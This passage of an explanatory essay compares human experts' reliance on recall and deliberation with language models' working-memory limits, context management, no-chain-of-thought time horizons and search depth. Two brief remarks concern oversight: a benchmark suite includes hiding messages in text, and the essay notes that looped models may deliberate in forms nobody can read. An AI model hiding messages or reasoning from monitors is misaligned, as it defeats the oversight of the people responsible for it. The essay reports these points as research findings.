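Older experiments point the other way. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite a 1992 review by Dennis Holding in which conditions that interfere with looking ahead but not with recognition seem to harm experts more than novices. If experts relied on recognition alone, such conditions should hardly affect them. The two findings are compatible if strong players can choose a decent move by recognition and a better one by looking ahead. An expert with no time to calculate would then play much worse than at their best but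 still beat a beginner.

An earlier analysis of Lichess games by Russek, Griffiths and others also found that players generally think longer in positions where thinking is worth more, and that this tendency is stronger in better players. Experts are better at deciding when to deliberate, rather than simply deliberating more or less than other people. The amortization view predicts this, but it is hardly evidence against the working-memory view, because a person with a small working memory also has good reason to save it for the positions that need it.

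### Plans that end in a stored value

The choice between recall and deliberation in these experiments is often a choice of how far to plan before relying on recall. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* calls this "plan-until-habit". A person works out the consequences of an action for the next k steps, then uses a stored value for everything that might follow:

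value of an action = rewards over the next k steps + stored value of the situation after that.

The person relies entirely on stored values when k is zero, and entirely on planning when k is large enough to reach the end. Suppose an action brings 2 units and leads to a situation with a stored value of 5. Someone who looks one step ahead values the action at 7. Someone who looks two steps ahead might find that the next step brings only 1 unit and leads to a situation with a stored value of 3. They would then value the action at 6, adding both rewards to the later stored value instead of using the 5.

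Earlier experiments mostly used tasks of one or two steps, which are too short to show whether people plan part of the way and then use stored values. In a three-step task, people did this, and they planned fewer steps ahead when they had less time.

If people plan in this way, a better stored value can let them stop calculating sooner and still choose well. It can also make a longer plan more worthwhile, because the plan ends in a judgement they can trust. The experiments show some of both effects. Strong chess players moved quickly in the position where more thought could not improve their choice. People learning four-in-a-row, where looking further ahead could still win them games, became faster and also planned more deeply.

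Stored patterns replace deliberation mainly when the answer they give is already good enough, and extend it when further thought could improve the answer. Limited working memory can explain why people stop planning after a few steps, and beginners do seem to stop sooner when their working memory is occupied. It explains less well why people who have learned to recognise more patterns plan further. An adequate explanation for that is that each step of a plan takes effort and practice reduces the effort. However, no experiment on people can remove the working-memory limit, so it remains possible that someone who could hold an entire game in mind would plan to the end and have no use for a stored value.

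## What limits language models have on the information they can hold and use

A language model's context window holds far more than the few chunks a person can keep in working memory. *The Position Curse* (2026) lists windows of about a million tokens for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, enough for all of *War and Peace*. A model that could reliably use all of that text would not have a limit comparable to that of human working memory.

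### How much of the text a model can use

In the simplest tests, a model must find a fact hidden in a long document. The best models now pass these easily, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, a standard set of long-context tasks, as largely saturated. In a harder test from OpenAI, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must retrieve the reply to a particular one. According to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million.

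Models do worse when they have to combine information than when they only have to find it. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Most models' scores declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, but some fell sharply beyond that. GLM-4.7, for example, scored 30.1 points at 128,000 tokens and 7.0 at 256,000. Making a task harder can lower scores as much as making the text longer. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several easier tasks of 128,000 tokens, but every model's score fell steeply as the tasks became harder. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites a test in which the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 instructions given at once.

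*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on chains of logical deduction that fitted easily into their context windows. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5, the best model, through 12 levels of deduction. Its accuracy dropped sharply between 14 and 16 levels and was close to chance at 22. The drop may not reflect a memory limit, because a longer chain has more steps that can go wrong, although a constant error rate per step would produce a more gradual decline. The researchers also capped the output of most models at 64,000 tokens, which may have cut some deductions short.

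The length of an input can itself reduce a model's performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that the performance of five models fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve everything relevant. The paper proposes having the model copy out the relevant passages before it answers, so that it works from a short text. This requires only some extra tokens.

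### How attention retrieves earlier text

Language models retrieve earlier text by a mechanism called attention. At each position, the network gives every earlier item a score for how well it matches what the current position needs. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the items' contents. The weight of item j is

e^(score of j) / (sum of e^score over all items).

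If the right item scores Δ higher than each of K others, its weight is

1 / (1 + K × e^(−Δ)).

With a lead of 5, the right item gets about 60% of the weight against 100 others, but only 13% against 1,000. It needs a lead of about 9.1 to get 90% against 1,000.

Attention could fail because it spreads over too many items. It could also settle on the right item, but other parts of the network may have mixed in the contents of similar items, which distort the answer. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested these explanations with the n-back task, in which people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. A 2024 study had found that ChatGPT, like people, did worse as n increased.

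Gong tested 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion weights, all far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and had them answer without a chain of thought. Gong measured performance with d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches, relative to how much those responses vary. A d′ of zero means the model performed at chance. The median fell from 2.57 for 1-back to 0.91 for 4-back. In 2-back, the models wrongly reported a match for 79% of letters that matched a letter next to the correct position, but for only 4% of other non-matches.

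When the models missed a real match, their attention was usually on the right letter. It was elsewhere in only 16% of misses in 2-back, and in a smaller share in 3-back and 4-back. Sharpening attention raised d′ by a median of 0.05. Gong then removed half of the information that identified the other letters, and d′ rose by 0.60. With this help, the largest model did better at 3-back than it had at 2-back without it. This isn't a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know which letter is right, but the result is strong evidence that interference caused many of the errors.

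The limit doesn't seem to be built into attention. Gong also trained tiny networks on n-back alone, and those with two layers did equally well from 1-back to 6-back, provided they had a suitable way of encoding position. If the shared-representation view is right, a network trained on a single task should have less interference than a general-purpose model, but Gong didn't test whether sharing explains the difference.

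### When old values get in the way

Psychologists use the term proactive interference for earlier information disrupting memory for later information. For example, a patient's earlier blood pressure readings might make it harder for a nurse to remember the latest one. Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for this effect in *Unable to Forget*. They used lists that updated the values of 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", between 3 and 400 times each. The updates came in mixed order, and the model then had to give the latest value for every category.

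Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled, and for many models it approached zero. At low and moderate loads, the wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category. People's recall in comparable experiments also worsens at first, but then levels off.

To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the lists the same and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked for two categories but less than 5% of the time when asked for 46. A model that looked up each value independently should have done equally well in both cases.

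Telling a model to forget the earlier values hardly helped. *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes this to the design of standard attention, which includes every earlier entry in each calculation and has no separate way to exclude outdated ones. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting an invented exchange in which a user asked for the current values and the assistant gave them, as if the task had ended, and then continuing the list. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

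Chain-of-thought reasoning didn't help much either. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that used a chain of thought, and only the weakest improved. The reasoning versions also often reached their output limits before they got to the longest lists. This is direct evidence that a longer chain of thought doesn't automatically remove interference, but all of these models predate May 2025.

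Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave a similar test to 39 models, some of them newer. Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300, but the models varied widely. With equal weight given to each tenfold increase in the number of values, average accuracy was about 91% for Claude Opus 4.5 (a score of 170.3 out of about 188), 53% for GPT-5 (99.2) and 12% for the older reasoning model o1 (22).

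These scores are only a rough guide, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. For example, in a companion test of memory for the first value, o1 and GPT-5 have the same overall score, even though o1 got 100% right with 300 values and GPT-5 only 38%. Similar items limit what both models and people can remember, but all 39 models did better on the first value than on the latest, whereas people more often forget the older information.

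Developers can evidently reduce interference, since Claude Opus 4.5 suffered much less from it than most of the other models. Astra's results on OpenAI's test also suggest this, though eight similar requests are far fewer than 300 values in each of 46 categories. An agent (a model that software lets act over many steps) can also avoid the problem if it can write and run code, because a short program can overwrite each old value with the new one and print the final list.

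### Thinking of a word without writing it down

A person can think of a word and keep it in mind without saying it. A language model has no obvious place to keep such a word between turns of a conversation, because it carries over only text and internal results that it could recompute from that text.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. They then asked, in separate conversations, whether it was 1, whether it was 2 and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model had chosen a number beforehand and answered honestly, the ten proportions of "yes" would add up to about 1. For 11 of the models the total was below 0.05, because they nearly always answered "no". One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers but 2.18 with three, so a total near 1 doesn't show that a model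 had a number in mind.

In a second game, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues told it the object at every question and supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and other properties, and it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. They blame the contradictions on the lack of a hidden memory, but the control result suggests that this is a small part of the problem.

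Hangman provides a cleaner test. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open models each choose a secret word, and a program guessed letters. After four turns, they continued the same game in several separate conversations. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret word was a particular word that fitted the game so far. The model passed if it said "yes" to the word it had revealed and "no" to the rest. Without a private memory, the models passed 2% to 12% of the time.

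Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that memory is necessary. Suppose that both CAT and CAR fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses T. The correct reply is "yes" if the word is CAT and "no" if it is CAR, but a model that sees only the conversation must respond the same way in both cases. The proof assumes that the secret word can vary between games with the same opening. A model that always arrived at the same word would answer consistently without remembering anything, but the models in the experiment rarely did this.

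When the software made each model rewrite a short private note on every turn, typically under 100 tokens, the models passed between 76% and 100% of the time. Four existing memory systems, which mostly stored and searched what the conversation already contained, didn't help. A note wasn't always enough. In another task, where the models played a patient with a secret illness, it raised the success rate of the larger GPT-OSS model from 26% to 96%, but that of the smaller Qwen3 model only from 12% to 18%.

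### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. A language model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can see of earlier turns. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods of managing context.

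On the standard harness, Astra carries forward visible notes it selects. The second harness also preserves its private reasoning between turns. When the record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much Astra reasons, but the gap is large at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
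|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled Astra's score. Astra apparently made up for some of its lost reasoning by thinking more. With its earlier reasoning available, its score was almost perfect even at low effort. It also cost less to run, about $17,300 instead of $26,100 at maximum effort, and used 49% fewer tokens in the games it solved on both harnesses. The amortization view would predict this saving.

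OpenAI found a similar effect in an earlier experiment. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction enabled, and that the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT uses both settings, which should also help it remember a secret word in Hangman.

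Managing held information may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so a harness that deletes it also puts the models in an unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning, so it is hard to tell what information Astra was reusing. A more decisive experiment would keep the harness the same and delete selected facts from what the model carries forward. Other comparisons change even more at once. For example, Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the standard one, but its harness also let the model run commands and work with files.

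### Summaries, memory files and stored skills

The notes Astra wrote on the standard harness resemble chunks in some ways. It invented a compact notation for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. A few symbols stood for several facts, much as a running time stood for four digits in SF's memory. But SF had stored his patterns in long-term memory over months of practice, whereas Astra made up its notation during the game and needed the notes in front of it.

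Summaries, unlike chunks, lose detail. A chess master who recognises a castled king can put every pawn back in place, but an agent can't recover what a summary left out unless it has kept the original. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes agents that divide a long document among themselves and combine their findings. When the task was to find the most common words in the whole document, the agents passed on too little information about their own parts, and their answers got worse as the documents grew.

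A memory file is more like the long-term working memory that Ericsson and Kintsch describe. The agent keeps the file's name in its context window as a cue and reads the contents when it needs them. Agent skills apply the same principle to procedures. A skill is a package of files containing instructions, and sometimes programs, that the agent can load when a particular kind of task comes up. Astra also wrote programs like these for itself when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze game, it wrote one program to find routes, then added others to fight and to predict the guards' movements.

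*SkillsBench* (2026) tested whether stored skills help by running 87 tasks from eight fields on 18 combinations of model and harness, with and without skills selected for each task. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Small models with skills sometimes matched larger models without them.

More stored material wasn't always better. Skills with at most three modules helped more than larger collections, and *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports that exhaustive documentation lowered the success rate by 2.9 points in an earlier version of the same test. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), skills helped less when agents had to search for them in a collection of 34,000. When that collection didn't include the skills selected for the task, the agents did little better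 than with no skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that most of the evidence comes from tests with hand-picked skills and agents that have no memory of earlier work.

SkillsBench is therefore good evidence that agents can use well-chosen stored procedures, but weaker evidence about the kind of caching human experts do. A chess master learns patterns from experience, whereas these agents received instructions that someone else had selected. The instructions may have helped by supplying knowledge the models lacked, rather than by saving them work they could have done themselves.

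### Capacity limits and computation costs

Interference is the closest equivalent in language models to the human working-memory limit. A user can't pay to remove it from a single forward pass, and in Wang and Sun's tests a chain of thought rarely helped. It is therefore a capacity limit for a given model, although accuracy usually declines gradually instead of dropping suddenly at a fixed number of items. An agent that can keep a table of current values in a file can mostly work around the limit by using more computation.

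The inability to hold an unstated word is different, because most of the models could not hold even one. They had nowhere to keep it, and a note of under 100 tokens gave them a place. The ARC-AGI-3 gap also seems to reflect expense more than a limit on capacity, since the same model nearly closed it with better records and spent less. But even at maximum effort on the standard harness, Astra scored far lower than it did with retained reasoning, so extra deliberation was a poor substitute for the reasoning it had lost.

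Notes, like extra copies of a network, help less when an answer depends on many items at once. An agent can check 500 instructions one by one after writing a draft, but a change that satisfies one may violate another. The agent also has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter later. More computation may still help here, though none of these experiments shows how much would be needed.

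The fourth premise of the argument from human experts is that more inference compute largely frees AI systems from human limits. This is thus more plausible for agents with notes and tools than for a model on its own. But agents escape these limits largely by storing and reusing results. On the standard harness, where Astra had less of its earlier work to reuse, it used more inference compute and still did worse.

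## Whether AI systems rely less on learned responses as inference compute grows

If inference compute replaced caching, AI systems would rely less on what they learned in training as they got more computation for each decision. Relying less could mean either that a system has cached less or that it does a smaller share of its work from the cache. The amount cached can grow while that share shrinks, just as a student who memorizes more each year but takes on much longer problems can do a smaller share of the work from memory.

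### Training and search in board games

Board-game programs are a good place to start, because their designers can switch off the search and see how well the learned part plays alone. In 2017 the company DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go. Like the earlier AlphaGo, it uses a neural network to guide a search. With search, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone had a rating of 3,055. A player who is D points weaker can expect to score

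1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game, which for a gap of 2,130 points is about one win in 200,000 games. The formula isn't reliable for gaps that large, but search clearly made an enormous difference.

But the network also owed its strength to search. During training, AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and in each position the search usually found better moves than the network had first suggested. Training then adjusted the network so that its first suggestions were closer to the result of the search, which turned what the search had found into a learned response. Later searches started from these better suggestions and could find even better moves.

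In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how training trades off against search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On small boards, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, until there was no search left to remove.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the program will play. Suppose a developer has spent 1,000 units of computation on training, and the program needs 0.15 units of search per move. Ten times the training takes another 9,000 units and reduces the search to 0.01 units per move, a saving of 0.14. After about 64,000 moves, the savings equal the extra training. Searching would therefore use less computation for a single tournament, but the extra training would use less for a program that thousands of people play against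 every day. This is the break-even rule for caching, with training as the effort of learning.

A neural network can play strong chess using only learned responses. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on 10 million games in which Stockfish, a leading chess program, had evaluated the positions. Without looking ahead, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, though it still played worse than Stockfish. Stockfish had produced its evaluations by searching, so the network had in effect stored the results of another program's search.

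### What language models can do without a chain of thought

Researchers can make a language model answer without a chain of thought, though this doesn't cleanly switch off deliberation. They usually describe the results as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, defines this as the length of task at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of an hour should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour.

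Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors published "Think Fast" (*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*) in June 2026. The study estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. It tests 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, which include maths, coding, factual knowledge, the use of software tools and safety-related tasks such as hiding messages in text. The researchers used instructions and limits on the form of the output to keep the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. They estimated how long each question would take a person with pencil, paper and a calculator. Some of these times came from existing data or small trials with people, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

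They then fitted a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the 50% time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each question in eight attempts. GPT-5.5 could solve questions without any reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure had doubled every 437 days. The trend was similar when they used only questions with measured human times.

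Models that can write out their reasoning have improved faster. METR originally found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days with a chain of thought. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference between this and their own result to written reasoning, which they say has produced most of the gains since GPT-4. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives METR's doubling time for software tasks since late 2024 as about 4.2 months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks over the same period, but at 80% reliability instead of 50%.

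| Tasks | Chain of thought | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 mixed benchmarks, in human time | No | 373 days | 2.0 times |
| 43 mixed benchmarks, in o3-mini's tokens | No | 437 days | 1.8 times |
| Software, METR's original estimate | Yes | 182 days | 4.0 times |
| Software, since late 2024 | Yes | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Cybersecurity, since late 2024 | Yes | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

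If these rates are roughly right, models are improving both with and without written reasoning, but faster with it. Suppose a model can do two-minute tasks without a chain of thought and 20-minute tasks with one. If the first length doubles every year and the second quadruples, after three years the model can do 16-minute tasks without a chain of thought and tasks of about 21 hours with one. The tasks it can do without a chain of thought are eight times as long, but their length has fallen from a tenth to about an eightieth of the length of those it can do with one.

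The comparison is seriously weakened by differences between the two sets of tasks. On METR's software tasks, a model can run programs, read the error messages and try again, while most of the questions in "Think Fast" require a short answer. Some of the difference in growth may therefore come from better tool use or from training focused on software.

A comparison on the same questions avoids this problem. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote "Think Fast", had earlier assembled 907 fairly easy problems from maths competitions. His *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. In a follow-up for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, he estimated the model's time horizon on such problems at 3.5 minutes without a chain of thought, and found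 that such horizons were doubling every nine months.

### GPT-6 Astra's jump

The trend in *Think Fast* ran to April 2026 and projected a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated Astra's horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra was much better than GPT-5.5 at tasks that take several steps. It scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles about abstract rules, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5, and 77% on competition maths, compared with 39%.

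The estimate is rough because many of the tasks were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the 31 with short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours. That figure depends on how the curve continues beyond the hardest tasks. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. With three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, it was 43 minutes. When they left out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied, it was about nine minutes.

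The assumption that Astra would fail at such long tasks is reasonable, because it did badly on some that take people only minutes. It solved 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKens, a related number puzzle. Its reliability also drops early, with an 80% horizon of only a minute and a half on the version of the curve where the 50% horizon is 19 minutes.

Even the lowest of these estimates is above the forecast for 2028. One model doesn't establish a new trend, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.5, from under a minute to about an hour, overlaps with Astra's. But Astra makes it less certain that the gap between performance with and without a chain of thought will keep growing. Tests that allow a chain of thought are also running short of difficult tasks. Help Net Security reports that two models had almost perfect scores on the longest tasks in AISI's limited set. *AI R&D-relevant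 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Recall and calculation in a single answer

A forward pass can involve calculation as well as recall, so not everything a model does without a chain of thought is caching. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include some factual recall, so their time horizon does not measure reasoning alone.

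Greenblatt checked whether a model was recalling answers by comparing its accuracy on easy and hard problems. Without a chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of the problems correctly on several well-known competition sets, and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model that calculates the answers should do worse on hard problems, so Opus 4.5 had probably seen these answers in training. Greenblatt therefore gathered less familiar problems, on which its accuracy did fall with difficulty.

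He then gave models filler to read before they answered, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler contains no information about the problem, but the network does some computation at every token and can use the results when it produces the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51% of the problems with the filler and 45% without it. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin and repeating the problem worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems, the numbers from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59%.

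The improvement is good evidence that the model was calculating, because extra room to compute shouldn't help much if it were only looking up stored answers. Earlier research had found no such benefit in models released before 2024, and not every recent model benefits. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53% to 32% with filler, although repeating the problem helped it. Greenblatt notes that the whole effect might come from arithmetic. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that 500 filler numbers raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 percentage points, but the effect on other tasks ranged from a small gain to a loss.

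Developers can also put more computation into the forward pass itself. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and a *looped transformer* passes it through some of those layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that uses its 22 layers twice. It does about as much computation per token as a model with 44 layers but stores only half as many layer weights.

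Looping lets researchers vary computation and storage separately. Raschka describes a 2025 study in which adding weights increased how much information a model could memorise, but looping hardly changed it. In separate tests, looping improved the model's performance on multi-step maths problems. In another study, researchers could choose how many loops a model used for each token. Using more than about eight loops added little on a test of choosing plausible endings to everyday descriptions, but continued to help with maths and programming.

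The magazine The Information has reported that Astra uses looping, and Raschka thinks it probably does, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the number of successive computations in the company's leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If Astra uses looping, some of its improvement without a chain of thought may come from more computation per token rather than more stored answers. A model that needs less written reasoning may therefore still be deliberating in a form that nobody can read.

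### How language models search

A chain of thought may also contain less deliberation than it appears to. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this with four-in-a-row, which van Opheusden and colleagues had used to measure how far ahead people plan. A model might play chess or Go from memory because they appear so often in training data, but four-in-a-row is less common.

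The researchers had 27 language models play four games against each of the others. They could read the complete reasoning of only 14, because the companies behind the others release only summaries. For these 14, they used GPT-5 to turn each of 9,696 chains of thought into a tree of the moves the model had considered, the replies it had expected and so on. They checked a sample of the trees against trees that people had drawn.

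In general, models that searched more won more games. When the researchers ran GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of reasoning effort, it produced larger search trees and won more games at the higher level. Its weights were the same at both levels, so the additional inference compute must have made the difference.

But the additional search helped mainly because the models considered more candidate moves. Their deepest line of play averaged 1.78 moves, counting each player's turn as one move, and no model averaged more than 3.48. The estimate for people, inferred from their choices, was four to six. Among models that considered the same number of candidates, those that looked further ahead did not win more often.

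Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models used the deeper parts of their trees at all. They gave every position a score h, based on features such as three pieces in a line, and assumed that the value of a move was

(1 − γ) × h + γ × (value after the opponent's best reply).

Suppose move A leads to a position with a score of 5, but the opponent has a strong reply that reduces it to 1. Move B leads to a position with a score of 4, and the best reply reduces it to 3. A player who relies entirely on looking ahead (γ = 1) chooses B, while one who ignores the replies (γ = 0) chooses A. The player chooses B whenever γ is above one third.

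The best estimate of γ was close to zero for every model. The researchers also directly compared the two extremes, ignoring the replies and looking ahead. When the two predicted different moves and one was correct, ignoring the replies was correct 1,236 times and looking ahead 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the reverse for people.

The scores only approximate how a language model judges a position, so the researchers also ran an experiment that didn't use them. They deleted parts of the chain of thought and let three models choose again. When they removed everything about the move a model had originally chosen and its final statement of the decision, the model switched to another move 32% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the model switched less than 5% of the time. Putting back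 the deeper analysis as well lowered the switching rate by at most 2.1 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that the models used their written reasoning but made little use of the deeper lines in it. However, a paragraph about the immediate move may contain a judgement that the model reached by looking further ahead, and once that judgement was written down, the model would no longer need the deeper paragraphs. The results also come from a single game and from models that are no longer among the strongest, so they may not apply to a model like Astra.

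Within these limits, the study shows how inference compute can grow without reducing a system's dependence on learned responses. A model that considers ten moves instead of three has to judge ten positions, and each judgement comes largely from training. The models that won more often also gave more weight to the opponent's threats, which is a difference in judgement rather than in the amount of search. For models that considered only a few moves, the moves they thought of already predicted much of the final choice, so these models were relying on a learned response before they compared any moves.

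People, by contrast, seem to plan further ahead as they improve. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models write deep analysis they don't use because they are under no pressure to save effort. A person who worked out long lines of play and then ignored them would soon stop doing so. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a model may be right to ignore distant positions if it often predicts them wrongly.

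Models still need a chain of thought for some problems, even though they neglected deeper lines in this game. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested models on problems such as parity, where a model sees a sequence of digits and has to say whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times. Without a chain of thought, the models did little better than guessing. The researchers also trained a small network to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity as it wrote. For parity, these predictions stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, when they became more than 90% accurate. The model evidently had to work out the answer in writing.

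On simpler questions, the internal activity sometimes roughly indicated the answer from the start. Xu and colleagues used such signals to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its chain of thought. The model could skip it on up to 16.2% of questions, with overall accuracy falling by only 0.03. Strong chess players do something similar when they move quickly in positions where more thought wouldn't improve their choice.

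### Training on successful reasoning

Developers now train language models on the results of the models' own deliberation, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search. The model writes several chains of thought for the same problem, and a program checks which ones end in the right answer. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in unsuccessful attempts less likely. As a result, the model can learn to immediately try a good step that it originally found by trial and error.

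A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group. It adjusts the model in proportion to

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Once seven attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of only 0.38. If all eight succeed, comparing them provides nothing more to learn. Similarly, in Collins's model of human learning, the more a person already expects a reward, the less it adds to a stored value.

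What the model stores in this way is usually a method rather than an answer. Xu and colleagues measured the effect by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that doesn't normally write long chains of thought, on their 12 kinds of task. It then solved them with about 1,000 characters of reasoning, compared with more than 10,000 for the general-purpose Qwen3 models. It did better than those models on the three tasks that most clearly required several steps, including parity, and about as well overall.

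A model with suitable training needed about a tenth as much written reasoning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because it is between different models, and Qwen3 might write long chains of thought even when it doesn't need them. A better experiment would compare one model before and after training at the same accuracy. The trained model also shows a limit to what practice can store. It still had to count the digits one by one to solve a parity problem, because it kept getting new sequences and had no answer to remember. Logan's participants could eventually skip the counting because they saw the same 80 equations repeatedly.

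Training on successful reasoning can also lead models to deliberate more. Xu and colleagues attribute the long chains of thought in models such as DeepSeek-R1 to this kind of training. If a model is more likely to succeed when it checks its work, training will make checking more likely. The length of its chain of thought is then partly a learned response.

Comparisons between successive commercial models are consistent with learned responses replacing some deliberation. Raschka observes that Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These comparisons can't separate the effect of training from that of a different design or more computation per token. A better model may also write less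 because it has fewer mistakes to correct.

The working-memory view implies that extra computation at the moment of choice makes stored responses less necessary. This kind of training reverses that expectation, because the extra computation also produces better solutions for the next round of training to store. A developer who lets a model reason for a long time about a million problems can then train on a million worked solutions.

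### The price of more deliberation

Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given score on various benchmarks had been falling by a factor of five to ten per year. They also noted that much of the progress in the highest scores came from models that cost more to run. As old tasks get cheaper, developers spend some of the savings on harder ones, so falling prices may favour deliberation less than they seem to.

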